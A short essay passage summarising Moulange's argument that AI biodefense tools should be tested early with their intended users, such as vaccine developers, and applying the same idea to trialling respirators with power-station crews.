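In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange describes a similar problem with AI tools for biodefense. Researchers often publish a tool that they say will speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers need it or can easily use it. He recommends giving prototypes to the intended users early and measuring how much they help, including through randomized trials with expert defenders. For respirators, that would mean letting power-station crews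 wear the first batch through normal shifts before the factory made millions more.
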